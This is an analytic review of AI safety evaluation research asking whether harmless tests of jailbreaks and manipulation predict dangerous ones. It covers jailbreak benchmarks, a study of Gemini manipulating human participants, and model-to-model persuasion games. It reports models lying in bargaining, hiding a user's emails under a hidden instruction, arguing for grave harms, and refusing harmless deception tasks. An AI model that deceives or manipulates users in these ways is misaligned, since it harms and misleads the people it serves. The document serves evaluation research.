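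Other evidence suggests that developers can protect one dangerous domain without protecting the rest. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than 75% of the test requests in a domain. Between xAI's Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number that experts found fell from 10 to 0 in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the chemical, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber domains. An evaluator who used the biology result to judge Grok 4.5 on explosives would have been badly wrong. In a human check, the automated judge missed a third of the successful biology responses, so the true number for Grok 4.5 may be above zero, but the same judge had found 10 for Grok 4.3.

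*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) likewise reports stronger resistance in categories that involve direct threats to human life. A proxy from another category would therefore tend to overstate how often models fail in these most serious cases. An evaluator could correct for this if the pattern were the same for every model.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (2026) offers weak evidence that attacks tend to succeed in the same harm categories across many models. For each pair of models, it correlates attack success rates across five harm categories. With one exception, the correlations between small models range from 0.69 to 0.97. The correlation between two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, is −0.13. With only five categories, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.99.

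### Predicting jailbreaks from a model's other answers

An evaluator may be able to use harmless queries to learn how susceptible a model is to dangerous manipulation, without counting how often the model is manipulated. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compares a model's replies with other models' replies to the same queries.

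They first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. They then measure how far apart each pair of models is across all the queries, and use those distances to place the models on a map, usually with eight dimensions, where models that answer alike are close together. To predict how often jailbreaks will work on a new model, they find its neighbours on the map and use the success rates already measured for them.

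They tried this on 79 models with queries from 11 harmful categories and one non-harmful category. For each category, they built a map from its queries alone, then predicted a model's success rate in every category by averaging the rates of its five nearest neighbours. Predictions from the non-harmful queries were about as accurate as those from the median harmful category, and more accurate than guessing the average rate of the other models.

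This is the best support in these benchmarks for testing with harmless queries, but it doesn't show that a model that accepts a false sum will also help with a weapon. The prediction uses the full text of the model's responses, not whether it gave in. It also requires existing results from testing neighbouring models with harmful requests. The non-harmful queries were the last messages of conversations from a jailbreak benchmark, so they may differ a lot from sums or trivia.

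Helm and colleagues' most accurate predictions used harmful queries as well as harmless ones. To identify the most susceptible quarter of the models, they drew queries at random from all the categories and combined the map with the share of those queries on which each model complied. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.25, this method scored 0.84 with 10 queries and 0.94 with 50, whereas a full test would have used 2,622 queries.

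Adding the map to the direct results reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by about 5 percentage points with five queries, but by only 0.3 points with 50. So the map adds little to the estimate of a new model's average success rate once an evaluator can run even a few dozen harmful queries on it.

General capability doesn't fully explain why the method works. Helm and colleagues also tested 100 versions of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, that differed only in their standing instructions. Jailbreaks succeeded between 22.1% and 79.6% of the time, depending on the version, and the combined method still scored 0.86 with 50 queries. Some of those queries were harmful, so the result doesn't show that harmless queries alone could distinguish the versions.

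The map may largely measure how readily a model refuses. The main scoring rule counted any response of at least ten characters as a successful jailbreak if it contained none of 30 refusal phrases. A language model used as a second judge ranked the models similarly and led to similar conclusions. When the researchers tried to make models safer by showing them an example of a refusal, compliance with harmless queries fell from 73% to 41%. Responses to harmless queries did reflect the change in safety behaviour, but as a greater tendency to refuse everything.

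A change that affects only one hazard would be much harder to detect. If new training makes a model refuse biology requests but doesn't change its other answers, harmless queries will place it almost exactly where it was before. The method would then miss an improvement like the one in Grok 4.5 or an equally narrow failure.

### When the procedure changes the ranking

Harmless and harmful tests often differ in scoring and in the number of attempts allowed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that either difference can overturn a ranking. They tried eight attacks on three small models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. One attack ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when success meant only that the response contained no standard refusal phrase. It ranked last, with a 2.7% success rate, when a language model also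 judged how specific and convincing the response was.

The scoring method matters when a harmless test is used as a proxy, because dangerous help is harder to score than a marker word. If the harmless test uses a strict check and the dangerous test counts any response that isn't a refusal as a success, dangerous help will look easier to obtain than it is.

The number of attempts can have an equally large effect. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna. The first succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, and the second on 64% with up to 25. When they allowed each attack up to five responses per request, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. This limit also reduced the number of separate searches the second attack could make, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

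If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An evaluator who makes more attempts at one target than another can misjudge which is easier to obtain. Suppose an attack obtains a harmless target on 5% of attempts and a dangerous one on 1%. An evaluator who tries the first once and the second ten times, counting the target as obtained if any attempt succeeds, will record rates of about 5% and 10%, and may conclude that the dangerous target is easier to obtain. Nguyen and colleagues observed the effect of repetition when they sent Llama 2 the 50 harmful requests without any attack. None succeeded on the first try, but when they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests got at least one successful response by the strictest of the three scoring methods.

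The order of the models was more stable than the order of the attacks. Under every scoring method, Vicuna was the most susceptible on average across the eight attacks, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2. With only three models, this is weak evidence that model rankings generally stay the same when the scoring method changes.

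## Studies with people as the targets

A successful test of dangerous manipulation could injure participants, so nearly all experiments with people use harmless or reversible outcomes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* is Google DeepMind's March 2026 study of whether the company's Gemini 3 Pro can manipulate people. It avoids causing real harm and instead uses small, apparent harms as an indicator.

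This restriction also makes it hard to check whether the proxy works. Researchers would need results on both harmless and dangerous manipulation from the same people, but they can randomly assign people only to the harmless kind. For the dangerous kind, they have to rely on real harms that occur outside their experiments, such as losses to scams and false confessions.

### Policies, investments and supplements

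The DeepMind study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement from 0 to 100, then either read a set of cards or exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In some conversations, Gemini was instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. In others, it had the same goal but was instructed not to deceive. The cards also favoured one side, so the study measures what a conversation adds to one-sided text, not the whole effect of persuasion.

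The researchers counted a participant as having reversed their view if they started on the opposite side from the model and crossed the midpoint. They counted a view as strengthened if the participant started on the model's side, or exactly in the middle, and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Participants could then act on their view in one of two ways, depending on the topic. They could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus; ask to see a financial adviser or stake a bonus on their investment plan; or ask to see a health adviser or give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

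The table compares the cards with the version of Gemini instructed to manipulate. Each cell gives the share of participants with that outcome after the cards, the share after the conversation, and the odds ratio.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed their view | 31%, 49% (2.10) | 35%, 65% (3.44) | 46%, 55% (1.42) |
| Strengthened their view | 47%, 56% (1.46) | 17%, 49% (4.76) | 58%, 59% (1.04) |
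| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 34%, 40% (1.34) | 17%, 20% (1.20) | 20%, 21% (1.07) |
| Donated, invested or paid | 12%, 15% (1.25) | 52%, 62% (1.52) | 10%, 11% (1.16) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in the two groups. In finance, 327 participants reversed their view after talking to Gemini and 175 did not, so the odds were 327/175, or 1.87. After the cards, 153 reversed their view and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the conversation had no more effect than the cards.

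By this measure, which compares Gemini with the cards, Gemini changed views most in finance and least in health. Without that comparison the order is reversed, with Gemini's rate of strengthening a view highest in health (59%) and lowest in finance (49%). The health cards were unusually convincing, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. So the results don't show that people are harder to manipulate about their health. Gemini may also have been less persuasive about health, since participants found it less helpful and more repetitive on that subject. DeepMind's researchers suggest that its safety training may be partly responsible.

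Changes of view also predicted action poorly. In health, the manipulative version reversed more views than the cards did, but it didn't significantly increase payments or requests for advice. In finance, it had a very large effect on views but no significant effect on requests to see an adviser. These requests are a strange measure of harm, because outside the laboratory a good adviser might talk the person out of a bad decision.

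The model argued for the safer fund with some participants and the riskier one with others, and each supplement had advantages and drawbacks, so the promoted choice was not necessarily a bad one. The study measured influence over choices in areas where bad choices can have serious consequences, but the choices it offered were close to harmless.

### What the differences between domains show

DeepMind's summary of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another. This is right about the level of success, since an evaluator who knew only that the odds ratio for reversed views was 3.44 in finance would have badly overestimated the one for health.

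The study compares the averages of separate groups, with each participant contributing results in only one domain, so it can't show whether the same people are easy to manipulate in different domains. It also tested only one model, so it can't show whether a model that is better than others at changing views on investments is also better at changing views on health.

Results also differed by country on every outcome in every domain. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most differences between the UK and the US were not significant. In health and public policy, participants in India strengthened their views less often but were more likely to take both kinds of action. Whether they looked more or less susceptible than the others in those domains therefore depended on whether actions or beliefs were measured.

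But these comparisons combine the different conditions. If people in one country sign more petitions whatever they have just read, they will appear more susceptible even if Gemini has no more influence on them than on anyone else. The policies and investment funds also varied by country. The differences between countries are a good reason not to apply one country's rate to another, but they don't show which population is easiest to manipulate.

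### Manipulative tactics and success

Counting manipulative messages would be an easier test than persuading people, and it would harm nobody. DeepMind's researchers tried this on the public policy conversations, using a language model to look for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and blaming an outside group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's messages when its instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't. (Both rates were more than twice as high in conversations with simulated participants.)

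Yet the two versions were about equally successful. The more manipulative one reversed 49% of opposing views and strengthened 56% of the views it shared, compared with 46% and 55% for the other. An evaluator who judged danger by counting manipulative messages would have expected a much larger gap.

Participants changed their views less often when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No tactic was significantly associated with whether participants acted. But Gemini chose when to use each tactic, so it may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting, which would make those appeals look less effective than they are.

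The tactic counts are also rough, because the language model that labelled the messages was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult ones. In the other two domains, the instructions to manipulate sometimes made a difference. In health, the more manipulative version reversed 55% of opposing views, compared with 41% for the other version. The researchers didn't count tactics there, so we don't know whether tactics explain the gap.

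DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that an online experiment without real harm necessarily differs from real life, and King says that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it. The company still uses these tests to judge whether a model could change beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm. It is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs. King suggests people might be more susceptible in these conversations, in which case the harmless tests would understate the danger.

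### An assistant that is always wrong

Harmless tests may also overstate how easily people give in. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had a language model argue for assigned answers to questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth shrunk to the same size. These targets are harmless, much like the false sum, but the questions are considerably harder.

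Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and included 123, 128 and 420 students after exclusions.

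The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's first answer | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Correct and confident (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
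| Correct and confident (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the adviser's last answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. In the third, it was always wrong, so the adviser succeeded only by talking someone out of a correct answer.

The participants' uncertainty explains some of the high rates. Jones and colleagues estimated that someone with confidence c would switch by chance with probability (1 − c)/2. In the first experiment, the average confidence on the last question was about 20%, which gives a chance rate of 40%. In the third, the chance rate was about 3%, so chance explains little of the 48% in the last row.

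Participants who were not told the right answers trusted two advisers equally, though one had been wrong four times and the other had been right four times. This is worrying when the manipulation is dangerous, because someone who takes bad medical or financial advice may not find out for months that it was bad. Knowing that the adviser was unreliable gave limited protection. Participants in the first experiment rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% adopted its last answer. The models that acted on notices they had rated untrustworthy showed a similar gap between judgment and action.

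The adviser shifted participants' confidence by as much as 48 points out of 100, whereas similar studies, many of them about politics, typically find shifts of 5 to 15 points. The adviser always disagreed in the last conversation, which left more room for a shift. Participants also earned nothing for being right and probably cared little about the answers. Using these results to estimate how easily AI could talk people out of a medical treatment would probably overestimate the danger.

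The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and had 386 people, recruited online, after exclusions. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. When the adviser argued for a falsehood in the last conversation, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time and humans 33%. Results from human manipulators may therefore understate how successful a language model could be with the same harmless target.

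### Who resisted the wrong answers

Most of these results compare groups, but Jones and colleagues also looked at which individuals gave in. In the first three experiments, participants completed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, a 54-item questionnaire covering ten traits, including self-control, attitudes to risk and need for cognition (willingness to think hard). People who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the adviser's answer. This is a weak relationship, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.1, and it was clear only when the researchers combined the three experiments.

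Need for cognition accounted for most of the relationship. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 points less likely to give in. After correction for testing ten traits at once, there was strong evidence that they shifted their confidence less (p = 0.009) and borderline evidence that they switched answers less often (p = 0.054).

Participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a subject were more often right at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. When the subject was probability, they may even have been slightly easier to persuade. But only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the experiments provide little evidence about how a physicist, or a doctor faced with false medical advice, would do.

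### Is there a general persuadability?

Psychologists have long asked whether some people are easier to persuade than others, whatever the subject. *An Overview of Persuasibility Research* (Janis and Hovland, 1959) distinguishes traits that affect how people respond to only certain messages from traits that affect how they respond to all messages. For example, a hostile person may readily accept calls for harsh punishment but resist other messages. A general trait would help predict how a person responds to any topic, speaker or setting.

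They describe this in terms of equations that predict how far a person will change their mind. In a simple version, with every score measured in standard deviations,

change on message 1 = w₁ × G + other influences,

change on message 2 = w₂ × G + other influences,

where G is general persuadability and the weights w₁ and w₂ show how much it matters for each message. If the two messages have nothing else in common, the correlation between the two changes is w₁ × w₂. With weights of 0.3, it is only 0.09. To reach 0.5, both weights would have to be about 0.7. So even if some people really are more persuadable about everything, a harmless test may be nearly useless for finding those who would accept something dangerous.

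Janis and Hovland also warn that a trait can appear general until researchers test it in a new setting. For instance, it might predict responses to newspapers and radio but not to conversation. They consider only real changes of opinion, not cases where people pretend to agree. This excludes some of the most harmful outcomes, such as a suspect signing a false confession without believing it.

### From a questionnaire to real scams

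In *We will make you like our research*, Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) developed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale and compared people's scores with their experience of fraud. They built the scale with 779 respondents, then collected usable answers from 6,609 people who had found the survey on a BBC website. These people reported which of ten kinds of scam they had encountered in the past three years, how believable each had seemed, and whether they had responded or lost anything. Forty-two percent had responded to at least one scam and 22% had lost something, so the study covers real harm, which an experimenter could not have arranged.

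The total score had a correlation of 0.246 with how believable people had found the scams. If both scores followed bell curves, a person in the upper half on the questionnaire would have about a 58% chance of being in the upper half for believing scams, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The total score explained about 2% of the variation in whether people had responded and 1% in whether they had lost anything, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.14 and 0.1.

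The traits may have more effect on whether people are drawn into a scam than on whether they then suffer a loss. When Modic and colleagues controlled for whether a person had believed and responded to a scam, the desire to be different from others was the only trait that still predicted losses at the 5% significance level. The odds of a loss were almost 12 times higher for people who had responded than for those who hadn't.

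The same scale predicts both who adopts a wrong answer and who believes a scam, but this is an extremely weak link between a harmless target and a dangerous one. If the two had only the traits on the scale in common, the formula above would give a correlation of about 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. The real correlation could be higher, because people may differ in ways that the scale misses. Neither study measured it, since Jones and colleagues didn't ask about scams and Modic and colleagues didn't try to persuade anyone.

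The scam results also depend on what respondents remembered and on who chose to take part. Three quarters of the respondents had a university degree. Respondents completed the scale after encountering the scams, and losing money to a fraud might change how impulsive or cautious people think they are.

### Suggestibility and false confessions

The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson designed a harmless test for police interviews, where giving in can be disastrous. According to *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, the examiner reads out a short story, such as one about a woman robbed on holiday in Spain, and asks the person to recall it. The examiner then asks 20 questions, tells the person they have made a number of mistakes, regardless of their answers, and asks all 20 again.

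The test gives separate scores for accepting misleading details and for changing answers under pressure. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to*, a 2026 paper on suggestibility and distrust of one's own memory, calls these Yield and Shift. Shift closely resembles the flip rate in tests of language models, but it also counts changes to answers that were initially wrong.

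The harmless manipulation here is getting a person to accept a wrong detail about a fictional robbery, and the dangerous one is getting a person to confess falsely to a real crime. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, a review, reports that about 20% of Icelandic prisoners and suspects and 33.4% of Scottish prisoners said they had falsely confessed. In a survey of 2,726 pupils in seven European countries whom police had interrogated, 13.8% said they had.

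These are group averages, so they don't show whether the people who score highest on the suggestibility test are the ones who confess falsely. They also don't show that Scottish prisoners are more suggestible than European pupils. The prisoners were probably interrogated more often and about more serious crimes, and each interrogation is another chance to confess falsely.

In *Measurement of Individual Differences in Children's Suggestibility Across Situations*, Scullin, Kanaya and Ceci (2002) compared individuals more directly in a study of 50 preschool children. They gave the children a similar test based on a video and held four suggestive interviews with each child about one event that had happened and one that hadn't. Among the 25 children older than four and a half, those who accepted more suggestions or changed more answers on the test also gave less accurate accounts of the real event.

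This result is encouraging for harmless tests, because the same children took the test and were interviewed, and the interviews resembled real ones. But there were only 25 children. In a group that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so studies of this size tend to exaggerate any relationship they detect. The test and the interviews were also very similar. In both, an adult asked a child leading questions about something the child had seen, and a child who resists those questions may not resist a stranger who offers a gift.

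### Two kinds of false memory

Research on memory shows that two tests of apparently the same weakness can differ greatly. In one common test, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and many later remember "sleep", which wasn't on the list. In another, people watch an event, receive misleading information about it, and later remember the false details. Both tests produce false memories without doing any lasting harm.

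In *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, Ost, Blank and colleagues (2013) tested 120 people for mistakes in remembering word lists and for accepting false details about security-camera footage. Both tests produced plenty of errors, but the average correlation between them was −0.01, so people who made many mistakes with the word lists were no more likely than others to accept false details about the footage. A single correlation from 120 people has a margin of error of about 0.18. The researchers ruled out unreliable scores as the explanation for the missing correlation.

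*Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks* (2025) reports a similar result for older adults. It adds a third test, which measures whether people wrongly remember a combination of parts from separate items. In two experiments, no two tests correlated significantly. In the second experiment, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.04 before correction for guessing.

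Other researchers have found a modest relationship. In *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions*, errors on word lists correlated with false memories of a video at 0.23 to 0.38 after controlling for age. The misleading details were related in meaning to what people had seen, just as "sleep" is related to "bed" and "rest". The correlation may therefore have arisen because both tests provoked the same kind of mistake.

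## Tests in which a model does the persuading

Researchers can use one language model to persuade another in experiments that would be unethical with people, but the result then depends on both models. As in the essay experiments, a low attack success rate may mean either that the target model resisted or that the attacker often didn't try to persuade it.

Suppose the attacker makes a real attempt in a share w of the conversations, and the target model gives way in a share y of those. If the target model never gives way without an attempt, then

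attack success rate = w × y.

An attacker that always tries to persuade a model that gives way 3% of the time will succeed 3% of the time. An attacker that tries only 5% of the time, against a model that gives way to 60% of attempts, has the same success rate. This matters most when an evaluator compares harmless and dangerous goals, because attackers tend to try less often when the goal is dangerous, which can make that goal look much harder to achieve than it is.

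### Willing and unwilling attackers

A model can be much less willing to deceive or coerce than to persuade. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a test of how well models do all three to one another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 13% of the persuasion tasks, 69% of the deception tasks and 95% of the coercion tasks across three settings. Suppose a target model gave way to 40% of real attempts of each kind. If Claude were the attacker and its refusals counted as failed attempts, the target would appear to give way to persuasion 35% of the time, deception 12% and coercion 2%.

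A model's willingness to persuade is also separate from its skill at persuading. In the essay experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, Grok 4.20 asked for the essay in every conversation but obtained it in only 12%. Qwen3.5-397B asked in 73% of its opening messages and obtained it in 34% of conversations. Among the smaller attackers, the older Qwen2.5-7B asked for the essay denying the Holocaust in nine of ten conversations, while the newer Qwen3.5 models never asked for it. An evaluator who saw only the success rates couldn't tell a willing but unskilled attacker from a skilled one that often declined.

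### Nine persuasion tests on fifteen models

If persuasion were a single skill that models always used when told to, harmless and dangerous persuasion tests would rank models in much the same order. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published tests to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2-3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the persuadee (the model to be persuaded) in every test that needed one.

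One test, in which a model is told to mislead a debate, did not meet the standard for reliability. The table describes the other eight. Its last column gives the rank correlation between a model's score on the test and its general capability, as measured by two benchmarks, one for knowledge and reasoning and one for following instructions.

| Test | What the model tries to do | Type | What the persuadee gives up | Correlation with capability |
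|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political view | Rational | Nothing | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational | Nothing | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational | A personal commitment | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Rational | Nothing | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Get a reluctant persuadee to agree to a harmless request | Rational | A personal commitment | 0.50 |
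| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a codeword without noticing | Manipulative | Nothing | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Con the persuadee out of money | Manipulative | Money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the persuadee of a false answer | Manipulative | Its answer | −0.57 |

The average rank correlation between these eight tests is only 0.25, and correcting for unreliable scores barely changes it. Across all nine tests, seven different models came first. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models, which the researchers ran themselves, but 0.00 among the five frontier models, where agreement matters most for safety.

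Scores on the rational persuasion tests correlate moderately with one another (0.56 on average). Scores on the manipulative tests barely correlate with one another (0.03) or with scores on the rational tests (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1, for example, ranked in the top two on four of the five rational tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulative ones. An evaluator who ranked models by how well they argue for eating less meat would therefore learn very little about how well they con people. However, the 0.03 is an average of only three correlations, because there are only three manipulative tests.

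The split between rational and manipulative tests also depends partly on how one classifies Benign Request. Dementaviciute and colleagues classed it as rational because its goal doesn't require manipulation, but its instructions offer the model fifteen manipulative strategies. On their classification, the correlation between two tests of the same type is about 0.40 higher than between two tests of different types. Other classifications of Benign Request reduce this gap to between 0.19 and 0.39, so the two types still separate, but perhaps only half as clearly.

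Grouping the tests by what the persuadee stands to lose gives a slightly larger gap. Tests with the same stake correlate at 0.56 and tests with different stakes at 0.13. The gap is limited evidence that results don't carry over from low stakes to high ones, because only seven pairs of tests have the same stake, and in six of them the persuadee has nothing to lose. The grouping therefore shows mainly that harmless tests agree with one another. Only one test involves money, and that money is imaginary, so these results can't show whether two high-stakes tests would agree.

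Dementaviciute and colleagues also tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, enough that one was likely to look significant by chance. Grouping by stake had a p-value of 0.021 before correction for the number of groupings and 0.23 after, and none of the eighteen was significant after correction. General capability also explains much of the pattern. When they removed its effect from the rankings, the gap between stakes fell from 0.42 to 0.12 and the gap between types of persuasion from 0.40 to 0.13.

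### When a low score means refusal

The main results count a refusal as zero, the same score as a failed attempt. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34, so scoring refusals as zero hides some of the agreement between the tests. More than half of the rise came from Claude Fable 5.1, which refused every game of MakeMeSay even though getting a model to say a codeword harms nobody. A model may refuse a harmless task like this because it objects to the deception itself.

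Counting only open refusals also understates the problem. In the False Claim test, a model is asked to write paragraphs of misleading evidence for false answers to 120 factual questions. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood instead of arguing for it. Refusals and corrections together made up between 12% of responses (EXAONE 4.0.1-32B, a model from LG) and 84% (Claude Fable 5.1). Models that declined more often in either way tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

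The models that most often declined to argue for the false answer tended to persuade best when they did argue for it. When GPT-5.6 argued for the false answer, the persuadee accepted it 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. But GPT-5.6 did so in only 36% of cases, so its overall score would be about 33% (0.36 × 91%) if its corrections never persuaded anyone. A model that declined only 12% of the time and succeeded in 63% of its attempts would score 55%. The test would rank that model as the better persuader, although GPT-5.6 would be more dangerous if someone found a way to make it cooperate.

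When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that argued for the false answer, the test's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in models' willingness to argue for false answers. However, models that often decline may still argue for the more plausible falsehoods, which would make them look more skilful than they are.

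### Does a model that manipulates in one setting do so in another?

Most of the scores that Zaman and colleagues used record what a model did, whether or not it worked, so they don't depend on persuasive skill. In a bargaining game, the researchers counted a lie when a model overstated the value it placed on some tokens by more than 10%. In a shared-pool game, they measured how much a model kept for itself instead of contributing. A model playing a seller scored higher when it answered more of a buyer's questions falsely or misleadingly, and a model on a committee scored higher the more it inflated its rating of a favoured candidate. The debate setting was the exception, because a model scored only if it moved a panel of three other models toward a falsehood.

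They ranked six models in each of these five settings, using conversations in which the instructions permitted manipulation. The table gives the rank correlation for each pair of settings.

| | Debate | Shared pool | Sales | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.23 | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.29 |
| Debate | | −0.60 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Shared pool | | | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Sales | | | | 0.26 |

The ten correlations average 0.055, and Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate, which is probably too strong a conclusion. With six models, a single correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none of the ten is close to that. If the five rankings were unrelated, the average of the ten would have a standard error of about 0.14, so the results are evidence against a strong general tendency, but a weak one could easily go undetected.

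The debate setting also pulls the average correlation down. Its correlations with the other four settings average −0.25, while the six correlations among those four average 0.26. This may be chance, but it would make sense if debate measures whether a model can persuade and the others measure whether it is willing to mislead. Averaging all five settings together could hide a modest tendency that the other four share.

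Zaman and colleagues later added a sixth setting, which they left out of the average. It comes closer to a harm a real user might suffer. A model sorted a user's email under a hidden instruction that gave it a reason to bury messages on one topic, such as billing complaints. With permission to hide these messages, Llama 3.3-70B had a suppression rate of 72%, after subtracting its rate of mistakes on other messages. GPT-5.5's rate was about zero. In the bargaining game, again with permission, the order was reversed. GPT-5.5 overstated its valuation in 59% of games, more than any other model, and Llama did so in 39%.

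An evaluator who used exaggerated bids as a harmless proxy for hiding complaints would have chosen Llama over GPT-5.5. The proxy would have worked for Claude Opus 4.7, which had the lowest overstatement rate (30%) and hid almost no messages. But overstating a valuation is a familiar tactic, and a model may treat it as acceptable in a negotiation while refusing to deceive the user it works for.

What led models to manipulate also differed between settings. In settings such as sales, where the falsehood was about a fact, models manipulated more when the truth would hurt their chances, and instructions mattered less. Instructions and rewards mattered more when a model misrepresented its own intentions or chose whether to act unfairly. In the bargaining game, a penalty large enough to make lying unprofitable cut the rate almost to zero for five of the models but hardly changed Llama's. A harmless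 test that varies only the instructions could therefore miss what makes a model manipulate in a more serious setting.

### Willingness to argue for harmful topics

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, built by Kowal and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI and several universities, measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. It instructs the model to argue for a statement to a simulated user who doubts it. A second model then judges whether the reply tries to persuade, and a third checks for refusals. The 600 topics are split evenly among six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions such as "cake is better than pie", controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers harmful, such as mass murder and torture.

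All ten models in the main comparison argued for the harmless facts and opinions every time. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most serious topics, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on around 30 each, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on hardly any.

This is a ceiling effect, the counterpart of the floor effect on very dangerous requests. When every model scores 100% on the harmless topics, those scores can't help predict which model will argue for murder. The rank correlation between the two categories is undefined, because the models all tie on the harmless topics.

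The ceiling also hides changes to a single model. When Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, its attempt rates on the five kinds of grave crime rose from 48–91% to 93–100%. It argued for harmless topics about as often as before, because that rate was already as high as it could be. A developer who tested only those topics would not have noticed that the safeguards were gone.

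A model may refuse to help with a dangerous act but still agree to promote it. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same acts that it had often been willing to promote. Its refusals of direct requests would therefore have been a poor guide to whether it would try to recruit someone else.

These figures depend somewhat on the judge. When five models judged the same set of conversations, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the most serious topics ranged from 56% to 65%. On a sample that Kowal and colleagues chose to include difficult cases, their main judge agreed with human labels 84% of the time. Neither source of error is large enough to explain the differences between the persuading models.

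Newer models differ even more from one another. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the gravest topics. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. More reasoning made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, whose rates were already close to zero.

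Changes this large can distort tests of other models. Suppose an evaluator uses GPT-4o as the attacker on a grave topic, and the target model gives way to half of all real attempts. GPT-4o tries 59% of the time, so the measured success rate is about 30%. If the evaluator switches to an attacker that tries 5% of the time, the rate drops to 2.5%, although the target is just as easy to manipulate. If both attackers were equally persuasive, the rate on harmless topics would stay the same, so the harmless test would seem to exaggerate the danger more than before, only because the new attacker tries less often on the grave topic.

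A model that is more willing to persuade isn't necessarily better at it. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that it was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that on one measure the odds of changing someone's view had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The estimates were so imprecise that even that difference wasn't statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence either way about skill.

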